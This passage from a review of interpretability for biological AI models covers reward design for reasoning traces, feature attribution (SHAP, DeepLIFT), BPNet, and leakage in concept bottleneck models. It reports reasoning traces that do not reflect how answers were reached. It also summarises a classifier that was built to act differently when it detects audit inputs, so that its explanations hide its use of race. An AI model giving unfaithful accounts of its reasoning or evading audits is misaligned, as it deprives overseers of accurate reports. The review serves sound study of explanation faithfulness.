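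### What the reward asks of the trace

After imitation, the builders used reinforcement learning to improve the GO terms. For each protein the model writes 24 responses. A program extracts the GO identifiers from each response, adds their broader parent terms, and compares the result with the protein's experimentally supported terms. The reward r is the weighted F score. Training then uses

A = (r − average r for that protein) / s

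where s measures the spread of rewards across the batch. Responses with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely.

This reward depends only on whether the trace contains the right identifiers. Suppose two traces for the soil bacterium's protein list the same correct terms, but one bases them on the helix-turn-helix that the protein has and the other on a zinc finger that it lacks. Both get the same reward. Because every token in a response shares the same A, a good score for the second trace also makes its sentence about the zinc finger more likely.

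The reward could still improve the reasoning indirectly, if bad reasoning tends to lead to bad terms. Arc Institute found some evidence of this in tests on short peptides with no recognisable domains. The version trained only by imitation made up InterPro entries for some of them. For example, it assigned a myosin domain to a fragment of GAD65, an unrelated protein, and proposed a mechanism based on that domain. The version with reinforcement learning never invented a domain in these tests and wrote that it had found no recognisable ones. Its traces were also about 60 words shorter on average. Domains are not part of the reward, so rewarding correct terms seems to have changed the reasoning text as well. However, the test covered only 22 sequences.

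*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to worry about imitation. The team trained more than 100 models on tasks that included BioReason's. A smaller Qwen3's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% after one pass through the traces to 90% after sixteen. On pathways not in its training data, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell to 68% by the thirty-second.

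Reinforcement learning then recovered some of the loss, adding about five percentage points on unfamiliar pathways. If imitation had mainly taught a general way of reasoning about pathways, more imitation training should not have worsened performance on new pathways. The decline suggests that models also learn patterns specific to the training examples, although Fesser and colleagues measured the answers and not the reasoning traces.

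### SynthPert's rationales

*Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces* (Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthPert, a model that predicts whether turning down one gene in a cell will make the activity of another gene rise, fall or stay the same. The researchers tried two ways of getting example rationales from o4-mini, a general model from OpenAI. In the first, o4-mini predicted the outcome and explained it, and the researchers kept only the correct cases. In the second, which they chose for the final method, they gave o4-mini the outcome and had it write a mechanism to account for it. Another model graded each rationale, and the researchers trained SynthPert only on those marked "excellent".

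Neither the grader nor BioReason-Pro's reward checks whether the reasoning produced the answer. The grader was instructed to judge only the reasoning, and the reward depends only on the answer.

Knowledge of the outcome can get into a rationale. In one example, o4-mini explains why turning down a gene called PFDN2 leaves another, VDAC3, unchanged. After several sentences about mechanism, it cites as evidence that experiments in these cells found no significant change, a result it had been given in its instructions.

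The rationales nevertheless seem to have been good training material. SynthPert was right 89% of the time, compared with 52% for both o4-mini and the same base model trained on outcomes without rationales. Phillips and colleagues thus compared training with and without rationales, which the BioReason study did not do. But about 85% of the genes in the data don't change, so a program that always answered "no change" would be right about that often. The outcomes-only model did much worse than that, which suggests it was a weak baseline.

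A fairer measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen gene that changed above one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. SynthPert scored between 0.70 and 0.79 on four cell types, against 0.59 or 0.60 for the outcomes-only model. This is good evidence that training on rationales can improve predictions, but it leaves largely open whether the finished model's own rationale explains its answer in a given case.

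Phillips and colleagues checked 17 of SynthPert's traces sentence by sentence. On average, 92% of the statements were true when the prediction was right and 76% when it was wrong, so false statements might give a biologist some warning that a prediction is wrong. In one of the failures, however, the trace contained an argument that turning down the gene COA5 would reduce the activity of another gene, RPLP0. That was the correct outcome, but SynthPert's recorded answer was "not differentially expressed".

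### Three cases from the builders

The best example for BioReason concerns PFN1, the gene for profilin-1, which helps cells assemble filaments of the protein actin. Given a variant of PFN1, the model correctly predicted amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Its ten-step trace began with a change from C to G in the gene, followed by faulty profilin-1, poor assembly of actin, disrupted transport along nerve fibres and finally the death of motor neurons.

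A biologist could examine every step in that chain. But most of the steps follow from general knowledge about PFN1, and the question had already named the gene and the actin pathway. The change from C to G is the step most likely to depend on the DNA, and the example doesn't show whether that step affected the answer.

Arc Institute searched BioReason-Pro's test set for predictions it could compare with published structures. One was for eEFSec, a protein that helps cells insert selenocysteine, a rare amino acid, into other proteins. Cells normally read the RNA letters UGA as a signal to stop building a protein. To insert selenocysteine there instead, they need eEFSec, an RNA hairpin called SECIS, and SBP2, a protein that binds the hairpin.

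The prompt listed no partners for eEFSec, and the closest protein in the training data matched only 44% of its sequence. In the trace, the model first used two domains to place the protein among the factors that deliver amino acids to the ribosome. It then inferred from the domains at the far end that this one carries only selenocysteine. Finally, it inferred that a helper connects the SECIS hairpin to the ribosome, and identified that helper as SBP2.

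Arc Institute overstates this result by describing it as a prediction from sequence alone. The prompt also contained InterPro entries, two of which marked domains as specific to selenocysteine. Biologists had known about the partnership since at least 2000, so Qwen3 could have learned it from its original training text. Recalling the right partner from such clues is useful, but less impressive than working it out from a sequence.

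The other case, CFAP61, is a better test of reasoning because the obvious clue is misleading. CFAP61, part of the machinery that moves sperm tails, contains a Rossmann-like fold, a shape common in enzymes, and some databases wrongly list the protein as an enzyme. BioReason-Pro's trace places the fold between a domain that directs the protein to the tail and another that joins two copies together, in a protein from a family specific to cilia (hair-like structures built like sperm tails). It then identifies the fold as a scaffold, which agrees with experiments.

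A program that only translated "Rossmann-like fold" into "enzyme" would have got this wrong, so the case counts against the idea that BioReason-Pro only restates domain names. But the prompt also included the family annotation, which may have been enough to give the answer without the model weighing one domain against another. Arc Institute also tried GPT-5.2, a general language model, on both protein cases, and it misidentified the protein each time.

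### What the attention maps can show

To find out whether these answers drew on the protein itself, Arc Institute examined the model's attention. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which collects information from earlier positions in the input:

output of a head = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The weights a are never negative and add up to 1, and each v carries information from one position. An attention map displays the weights.

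For eEFSec, the researchers took the weights at the word just before SBP2's name. The weights were highest on the domain that meets the SECIS hairpin, and higher on the residues that touch the hairpin than on others. Arc Institute concludes in its announcement that the model was "looking at the right evidence" for this protein. For CFAP61, the researchers took the weights at the word "scaffold". These were concentrated on three residues that line up with parts of an enzyme's active site but now bind dynein, the motor protein that drives the tail. Arc Institute writes that all the matching active-site positions have changed, although its own list marks one of the three as conserved.

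The maps make that possible but don't establish it. A residue with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero, and later layers may ignore a head's output. ESM3 also mixes information from the whole protein into each residue's embedding, so a high weight at one residue doesn't necessarily mean the model used the amino acid there.

The choice of map also matters. The researchers picked the word by hand and chose a head partly for how specifically it highlighted the region of interest, using the top-ranked head for eEFSec and the second-ranked one for CFAP61. With so many heads to choose from, some may highlight an interesting region by chance. In eEFSec, the contact residues touch the RNA hairpin, not SBP2, the partner named in the model's output.

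Arc Institute's study of GO-GPT is stronger on this point because it averaged the attention weights over every head and layer. In 63 proteins that GO-GPT had labelled as DNA-binding, a residue known to touch DNA received more attention than one that didn't about 81% of the time. The match between attention and biology is consistent, but it is still a correlation.

The researchers could test the claim directly by changing the three residues in CFAP61 back to those of a working enzyme, then rerunning the model to see whether it still answered "scaffold". They could also alter the part of eEFSec that touches the hairpin and see whether the model still named SBP2. Arc Institute reports neither experiment.

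The researchers did run something close to an intervention on two working proteins that another AI model had designed and that resemble no known protein. They kept each sequence the same and changed the organism named in the prompt. For one protein, BioReason-Pro predicted a ribosomal protein when the label was *E. coli*, a DNA-binding repressor for the K12 strain, a membrane protein involved in infection for the O157:H7 strain, and a translation factor for humans. GO-GPT's suggestions also changed with the label, so the label may have affected the answer through them. Each answer came with a detailed mechanism, and a biologist who saw only one would have had little reason to suspect that the label mattered so much.

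In the BioReason-Pro preprint, the model's builders acknowledge that it remains an open scientific question whether the model learns "genuine biological reasoning or sophisticated imitation of reasoning patterns".

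## The case for explaining a black box afterwards and testing the result

Rudin directs her warning about misleading explanations mainly at people such as doctors and judges, who act on a prediction straight away. Biologists can usually run an experiment first. If an explanation points them to the wrong stretch of DNA, they mutate it, see no effect and lose some weeks of work. For them, an explanation only has to be right often enough to be worth testing.

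Defenders of post-hoc explanation recommend training the most accurate model available, extracting hypotheses from it and testing them in the laboratory. They put accuracy first because a model that predicts poorly has probably missed part of the biology, and no explanation of the model can recover what it missed. Built-in parts can also limit what researchers can learn from a model, since designers have to choose them in advance. The splicing network of Liao and colleagues learned its own patterns but could combine them only in the way its designers had fixed.

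Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach in *From Prediction to Mechanism*, a review of work on plants and their microbes. They suggest using explanations to narrow down which genes, microbes and molecules are worth testing, then disturbing those candidates in experiments to separate causes from correlates.

### How the scores are computed

Gradient-based methods use the network's own derivatives. For a model f and a feature xⱼ, the gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. It can miss features with large effects. Suppose a model's output rises with a protein's arginine content and then levels off. For an arginine-rich protein the gradient is close to zero, although removing all the arginine would change the classification. Integrated gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline input r, such as a protein with no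 arginine, and averages the gradient along the straight line from r to the actual input x:

scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ between r and x)

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no access to the network's interior. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising

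Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g become the scores, so the scores describe the black box only near this input.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out a team's winnings among its players. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

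The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording the change in expected output when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, software usually has to approximate the sum.

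### Two correct answers for one prediction

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be "known", and different definitions can change the scores completely. Suppose a model reads only gene A and outputs its value, so f(A, B) = A. Gene B is always identical to A, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. We want to explain the output for a cell in which both genes are 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two genes' scores must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

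Interventional SHAP sets the known features to their values and draws the others from their usual range, ignoring any link between them. Conditional SHAP draws the others only from cases that match the known features. The two versions disagree in one place:

| Known features | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
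| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Setting B to 1 by force tells us nothing about A, so the interventional value stays at 0.5. Observing that B is 1 tells us that A is 1 too, so the conditional value rises to 1. With two features, each order of revealing them has a weight of one half. The interventional scores are

φ(A) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ(B) = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional scores are

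φ(A) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ(B) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Both sets follow correctly from their definitions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a nearly identical case and calls the conditional result misleading, because B has no effect on the output. That seems right if the aim is to describe the model faithfully. But interventional SHAP has to run the model on a cell with A at 0 and B at 1, which never occurs, to find that B has no effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies this as the drawback of the interventional version. The conditional version needs an extra model of how the features relate to one another.

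A biologist looking for genes to test may still prefer the conditional scores. If B causes a disease and A only follows it, interventional SHAP would drop B from her list because this model happened to use A instead. Similarly, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that, with gene-activity data, conditional scores recovered more of the relevant genes when a model had been trained to use as few genes as possible. Interventional scores did better on a model that spread its weight across correlated genes.

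### BPNet and the spacing of binding sites

The fullest example of the explain-then-test approach is *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021). Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and switch genes on or off, and each recognises a short pattern of bases called a motif. The researchers wanted to know whether the distance between motifs affects binding, which had been hard to settle because motifs are short and appear in many arrangements.

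The researchers measured, to the nearest base, where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. They then trained a deep network, BPNet, to predict the shape of the binding signal across regions of 1,000 bases. On chromosomes left out of training, BPNet located the peaks about as well as a repeat of the experiment. It was much worse than a repeat at predicting the total amount of binding, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeats. Adding layers, which let each prediction draw on a longer stretch of DNA, improved accuracy, especially for Nanog. This supports the argument for putting accuracy first, because the most surprising finding concerned Nanog.

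To explain the predictions, the team used DeepLIFT, a method that compares the output for a sequence x with the output for a reference r and divides the difference among the bases:

f(x) − f(r) = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The team chose an all-zero reference because its scores best matched the changes in the model's output when they mutated one base at a time. A second program aligned the high-scoring stretches from all 147,974 regions and grouped them into 51 recurring patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of those came from repeated elements, chiefly the remains of virus-like sequences that had copied themselves around the genome. The other 33 were recognisable binding motifs, and the team selected 11 of them for further study.

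These scores showed which bases mattered but not how the distance between motifs changed binding. For that, Avsec and colleagues experimented on the model:

1. They placed motif A in random DNA and recorded the predicted height of the binding peak, h(A).
2. They added motif B at a distance d and recorded the new height at A, h(AB).
3. They repeated this for many distances and plotted the ratio h(AB) / h(A).

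A ratio above 1 means that motif B helps the factor bind at motif A. For Nanog, the ratio rose and fell with distance about every 10.5 bases, and so did the DeepLIFT scores around Nanog motifs. DNA makes one full turn in about that length, so Nanog seems to bind better when its partner sites lie on the same side of the helix. A Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding nearby, but a Nanog motif had little effect on predicted Sox2 binding. The joint Oct4-Sox2 motif helped other factors bind up to about 150 bases away, roughly the length of DNA wrapped around one nucleosome, the protein spool cells use to pack their DNA.

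Avsec and colleagues then checked for this periodic spacing in the genome. Real Nanog motifs tended to be spaced at multiples of about 10.5 bases, and Nanog bound more strongly at those distances. The pattern was in the measurements, but earlier analyses had not found it.

To test BPNet's predictions in living cells, the researchers chose one region with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other, and grew three cell lines for each edit. The results matched the predictions. Breaking the Sox2 motif eliminated Sox2 binding there and sharply reduced Nanog binding, including at the intact Nanog motif. Breaking the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged but weakened other Nanog binding nearby.

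The edits are good evidence that Nanog depends on Sox2 and not the other way round, at least at this site. They did not test the 10.5-base rule directly, because neither edit moved a motif. The researchers could test it by inserting about five bases between two motifs, which would turn one to the far side of the helix, and seeing whether binding fell.

### PISA and the effects that cancel out

A DeepLIFT score reduces a base's effect on a whole region to one number. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) found that this can hide a motif completely. Their method, PISA, computes a separate Shapley value P(i→j) for the effect of each input base i on the prediction at each position j. Biologists can view the resulting grid as a heat map.

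In fruit-fly embryos, the team used the grid to find a run of alternating C and A bases that made DNA less accessible at its centre and more accessible on both sides. At the site where they first noticed it, these effects cancelled out, so the ordinary score for total accessibility didn't detect it. When the team then scrambled 712 of these repeats in the model's input, the predicted dips in accessibility flattened, but the predicted totals barely changed.

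PISA also helped the researchers correct a model. To map nucleosomes, biologists often digest DNA with an enzyme called MNase and sequence the pieces that the nucleosomes protected. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and a model trained on the data learns this bias along with the biology. The bias appeared on the PISA map as a narrow band because it affects only nearby positions. A base that moves a nucleosome should affect both of its ends, while one that influences the enzyme affects only the nearby cut. The team therefore subtracted the map for one end from the map for the other to isolate the bias, then trained a new model that largely excluded it.

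McAnany and colleagues used the new model to search for mutations that would slide a nucleosome off a binding site in yeast. One design changed three bases, and in living yeast those changes moved the nucleosome in the predicted direction. A second design also worked, but the model's prediction for a third was wrong. These experiments tested the model's predictions, not the PISA maps, although the team had used PISA to correct the model for the enzyme's preferences. They add that the maps show which sequence rules a model learned, not which proteins carry them out in the cell.

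### Hypotheses from inside the network

Researchers can also analyse a network's internal values, not just its inputs. Goodfire, a company that specialises in this, studied Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente, another company, built to analyse human DNA and its chemical marks. The version Goodfire examined detects Alzheimer's disease from loose DNA fragments in blood. The analysis suggested that the model relied heavily on fragment length. Goodfire tested this by training a much simpler classifier on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. According to *Life Sciences*, Goodfire's overview of its projects, the classifier also worked on an independent group of people.

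That second group makes it less likely that the signal came from how one laboratory handled its samples. The test used patient data, so it supports a link between fragment length and the disease but doesn't show what causes it. The black box also led to a simple model that people can read, which Rudin would probably approve of.

Other work from 2026 gives less reason for confidence. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied this tool to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases. These matches alone do not show that the models had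 learned how genes control one another.

In a follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this by switching features off and recording how later features responded. Kendiukhov then compared the implied effects with experiments in which biologists had turned genes down in cells. The direction was right 56.4% of the time, little better than chance. The features seem to reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which gene drives which.

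A label can also fit a feature in some organisms and not others. Evo 2's developers reported an internal feature that marks prophages, viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on new genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave a noisy signal in others, and overall it was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2.

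### Catching a model that is right for the wrong reason

Post-hoc explanation can also give a reason to reject a result. Published studies had reported that deep networks could identify the mutation driving a tumour from an ordinary microscope slide, which pathologists cannot do by eye. *Explainable AI busts open black boxes*, from the Carney Institute for Brain Science, describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University investigated the claim for KRAS, a gene behind about a fifth of lung cancers.

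The group used a laser to cut clusters of cells from tumour samples, then tested each cluster's molecules for a KRAS mutation. They could then check the model's answer for individual clusters, not just for a whole slide. If KRAS mutations visibly changed the cells, a model trained on these clusters should have been able to find the change, but it was often wrong.

On ordinary slides, the group found that the model relied on signs of inflammation. Inflammation is weakly associated with the mutation, so the model was right about most slides, but tissue can be inflamed for many reasons unrelated to cancer. A doctor who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known that the model relied on inflammation. The explanation was useful because it identified this shortcut, but much of the evidence that the model could not detect the mutation came from the molecular tests.

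### Which objections still stand

The best-known objections date from before 2025, and they differ in how much damage they do to this approach.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so any faithful explanation should have changed. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, kept highlighting the same sensible-looking outlines. Plain gradients did change, so the result counts against particular methods, not post-hoc explanation as a whole. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same fault in many related methods but not in DeepLIFT, which BPNet's developers used. Researchers can run the randomization test on any new method and discard those that fail. McAnany and colleagues also show that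 PISA maps can be computed by mutating bases in the model's input, which provides a check that doesn't rely on passing scores back through the network.

The objection that explanations can be manipulated is harder to dismiss. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that used race to classify real people but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature whenever it received the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then attributed the classifier's decisions mostly to the harmless feature. A biologist who trains her own model has no reason to deceive herself, but she should worry about a model from a supplier who wants it to pass an audit.

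A model can also have this weakness by accident, because training does little to constrain its behavior on unrealistic inputs. In the earlier example, models that use gene A, gene B or the average of the two would give identical outputs for every real cell. Researchers still disagree about when to use interventional scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, cites one group that recommends them for almost all uses and another that rejects them for risk management because they rely on cases that never occur in the data. This is less of a problem for DNA models, since a laboratory can make most of the altered sequences.

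Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise the most serious objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would get on its own when the features don't interact.

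Suppose a model's only input is a gene's activity, and the growth it predicts rises until activity reaches 6 and then falls. At an activity of 7 the prediction is 0.8, and the average prediction is 0.5, so completeness requires the gene's score to be 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Raising the activity to 8 would lower the prediction to 0.7, even though the positive score looks like a reason to raise it. The score compares the current prediction with the average, but the biologist wants to know how changing the activity from its current level would affect growth.

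Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any reasonably flexible class of models. Suppose a user relies on the score alone to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an input. Let specificity be the chance that she keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. Then

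specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. This is a worst-case result, and the scores might still work well on typical networks, so the researchers trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

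The theorem still holds, and it applies to recent methods based on Shapley values. Its proof assumes continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to inputs with more than a few possible values, so it may not apply to a single DNA base, which has only four. The safer response is to follow their advice and decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model on many altered inputs to find out. Avsec and colleagues did this by moving motifs around in random DNA, and McAnany and colleagues did it by scrambling the CA repeats. Both teams used the scores to decide where to look and got better evidence by running the model on altered inputs.

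The remaining objection is that explanation methods disagree. Chen and colleagues cite work in which different methods picked different top genes for classifying the same tissues. Even one method can give different scores when a researcher changes its baseline or runs it again. They recommend applying several methods with a range of settings, measuring how stable the scores are, and testing the methods on cases where the mechanism is already known. This is sensible, but looking for agreement can't resolve a disagreement between methods that measure different things. In the example with genes A and B, averaging the interventional and conditional scores would give B a score of 0.125, which measures neither thing.

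Chen and colleagues also warn against showing only the examples in which an explanation matches known biology, and they praise the BPNet study for reporting all 51 patterns. The same caution applies to experiments. Avsec and colleagues edited one region of the mouse genome, and McAnany and colleagues tested three yeast designs. These are too few tests to estimate how often a hypothesis from an explained black box is right. A fairer trial would test a random sample of such hypotheses and some that biologists chose without the model, all in the same way.

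## Do named components do what their labels say?

The case for built-in explanation depends on its labels being accurate. When a concept bottleneck model labels a protein "helix-turn-helix: 0.9", our biologist assumes that the number stands for the motif and that the rest of the model used it that way. Training doesn't guarantee either assumption. It rewards the network for producing a high number when the motif is present and a low one when it is absent, but the number may also encode other information.

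### How a concept comes to carry more than its name

Suppose a model has only this one concept and uses it to predict whether a protein binds DNA. Every protein in the test set has the motif, but half of them have lost the amino acids that grip DNA. The first stage gives 0.9 to the proteins that bind and 0.8 to those that don't, because it has also picked up a difference in surface charge. The second stage computes

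s = 100 × (helix-turn-helix) − 85

A value of 0.9 gives a score of 5 and a probability of about 0.99, while a value of 0.8 gives a score of −5 and a probability of about 0.01. The model classifies every protein correctly, and the concept also appears perfectly accurate because both values round to "present". But the prediction depends entirely on the 0.1 difference between the values, which reflects charge rather than the motif.

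This is leakage, and it can also make corrections lead to wrong predictions. If the biologist corrects a 0.8 to its true value of 1, the score becomes 15 and the model wrongly calls the protein DNA-binding with near certainty. Leakage could explain why supplying the true concept values slightly increased the error in one version of Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model.

Two studies from 2021 drew attention to the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They tested it on images of other digits, to which neither concept applied. The concepts should have been useless, but the model did better than chance. Margeloiu and colleagues applied feature attribution to concept bottleneck models and found that the concept predictions did not depend on meaningful parts of the image. Their evidence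 has the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, but it is consistent with Mahinpei and colleagues' result.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it holds all the information about a concept, and minimal if it holds no other information. Ordinary concept training encourages only sufficiency. The values 0.9 and 0.8 are sufficient for "helix-turn-helix" but not minimal.

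### Measuring leakage

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to put a number on leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Apart from scaling, the first is the average over all concepts of

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's estimate, y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. In the protein example, the true concept is the same for every protein, so it reveals nothing about binding. The estimate reveals the answer completely, which gives one bit of leakage when the two classes are equally common. The second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, to detect whether one concept carries information about another.

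*Measuring What Matters* reports these scores for four designs, each trained once. On the first measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers and so has more room for stray information, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The fourth design, an energy-based model, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts kept their meaning even though the prediction didn't use them, so a low leakage score is no evidence that a model uses its concepts.

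Checking the concepts' accuracy won't reveal leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that identifies men in photographs partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage of this kind doesn't directly affect accuracy. The paper's leakage score ranks the concepts by how closely their true values track the answer and starts with the least related. It then measures how much better the model's estimates predict the answer than the true values do, and counts any excess as leakage.

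All such scores estimate information from limited data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the estimate was. They tested their own measure mainly on synthetic data.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two simpler tests. One gives each training image the concept labels of another image, picked at random, and retrains the model. The labels now carry no information about the image or its class, so a model that still predicts the class must be getting that information some other way. The other test replaces a normally trained model's concept estimates with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something besides those values. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. An earlier design, the label-free concept bottleneck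 model, leaked strongly because its last layer predicted the class from the exact strength of each concept.

### What it costs to stop it

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage removes the leak completely in the protein example. Accuracy then drops to 50%, because one concept was never enough to answer the question, and the designer can tell from the drop that a concept is missing. But rounding doesn't prevent every leak. If the two stages train together, the first can still get a concept wrong in a pattern that correlates with the answer, and having many concepts allows many such patterns.

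Some designs openly let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the second stage of these designs as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the input, and notes that removing ψ(x) can substantially reduce accuracy. The residual in Steerling-8B is one such bypass, though Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction depends on it. A user who knows that amount is better off than one who trusts a bottleneck that leaks.

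### Right answers through wrong concepts

Some models pass their concepts to fixed logical rules instead of a learned second stage. The rules are then completely readable, but the concepts may still mean the wrong thing. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop every time. But an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency, so one that reuses this model's concepts will then drive at pedestrians.

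A small biological case shows how easily this happens. Suppose the rule is that a protein counts as a nuclear receptor if it binds DNA and binds a hormone, and training checks only the final answer. For a protein with both properties, the model has to output "yes, yes". For each of the other three combinations, it can output any pair except "yes, yes" and the rule will still return the correct "no". That leaves

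1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

consistent ways of assigning the concepts, and only one is the intended one. Another swaps the two concepts throughout. A biologist who asked the swapped model for a list of DNA-binding proteins would get the hormone-binding ones, although its record on nuclear receptors was perfect.

More data of the same kind can't help, because all 27 assignments already give the right answers. Labelling some of the concepts helps, as does training on several tasks that share them. The architecture can also help. If one part of the network receives only the DNA-binding region and another receives only the hormone-binding region, each must compute its own concept, and the rule then excludes every assignment except the intended one. This requires someone to know in advance where those regions are, and nobody may know that for a little-studied protein.

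### Networks wired like a cell

Biologically informed networks take their labels from databases. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (2018) introduced DCell, an early and influential example that predicts how well yeast grows after researchers delete some of its genes. The genes are the input. Each GO term has its own group of at least 20 neurons, which receives signals only from the term's more specific child terms and from genes that biologists have assigned to that term. The signals move up the hierarchy from small subsystems to larger ones until they reach a single output, growth.

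Ideker writes in *Developing the D-Cell* that DCell has 2,526 subsystems and was trained on several million genotypes. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, it predicts growth about as well as an unconstrained network. If a gene deletion produces a strong output in the neurons labelled "DNA repair", a biologist can infer that the deletion disturbed DNA repair. About a fifth of the subsystems accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

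P-NET uses the same idea for prostate cancer. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it to tell primary tumours from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment. Each gene has one node, which receives three facts about the tumour: whether the gene is mutated, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether it has lost the gene. Five further layers hold 3,007 pathways from a database called Reactome, from narrow ones to broad ones. Each layer computes

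y = f((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the previous layer's output, W holds the learned weights, b is a list of constants, and f squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. M is a grid of ones and zeros. It has a one wherever Reactome links a gene to a pathway, or a pathway to its parent, and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying W by M entry by entry deletes every connection that the database doesn't contain. P-NET has about 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

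P-NET learned from 1,013 tumours and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on those held back for testing, outperforming standard methods such as logistic regression and decision trees. In two separate groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones. Some of its errors may have been useful, because patients whose primary tumours it wrongly called metastatic were more likely to show signs that the cancer had returned.

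### Why the units still need a post-hoc score

A biologist can see from P-NET's wiring which genes feed the node "cell cycle checkpoints", but not how much that node mattered for a prediction, because the node's output passes through several more layers and mixes with hundreds of others. P-NET also makes a separate prediction from every layer and averages them, so a gene can influence the result without its signal passing through any pathway node.

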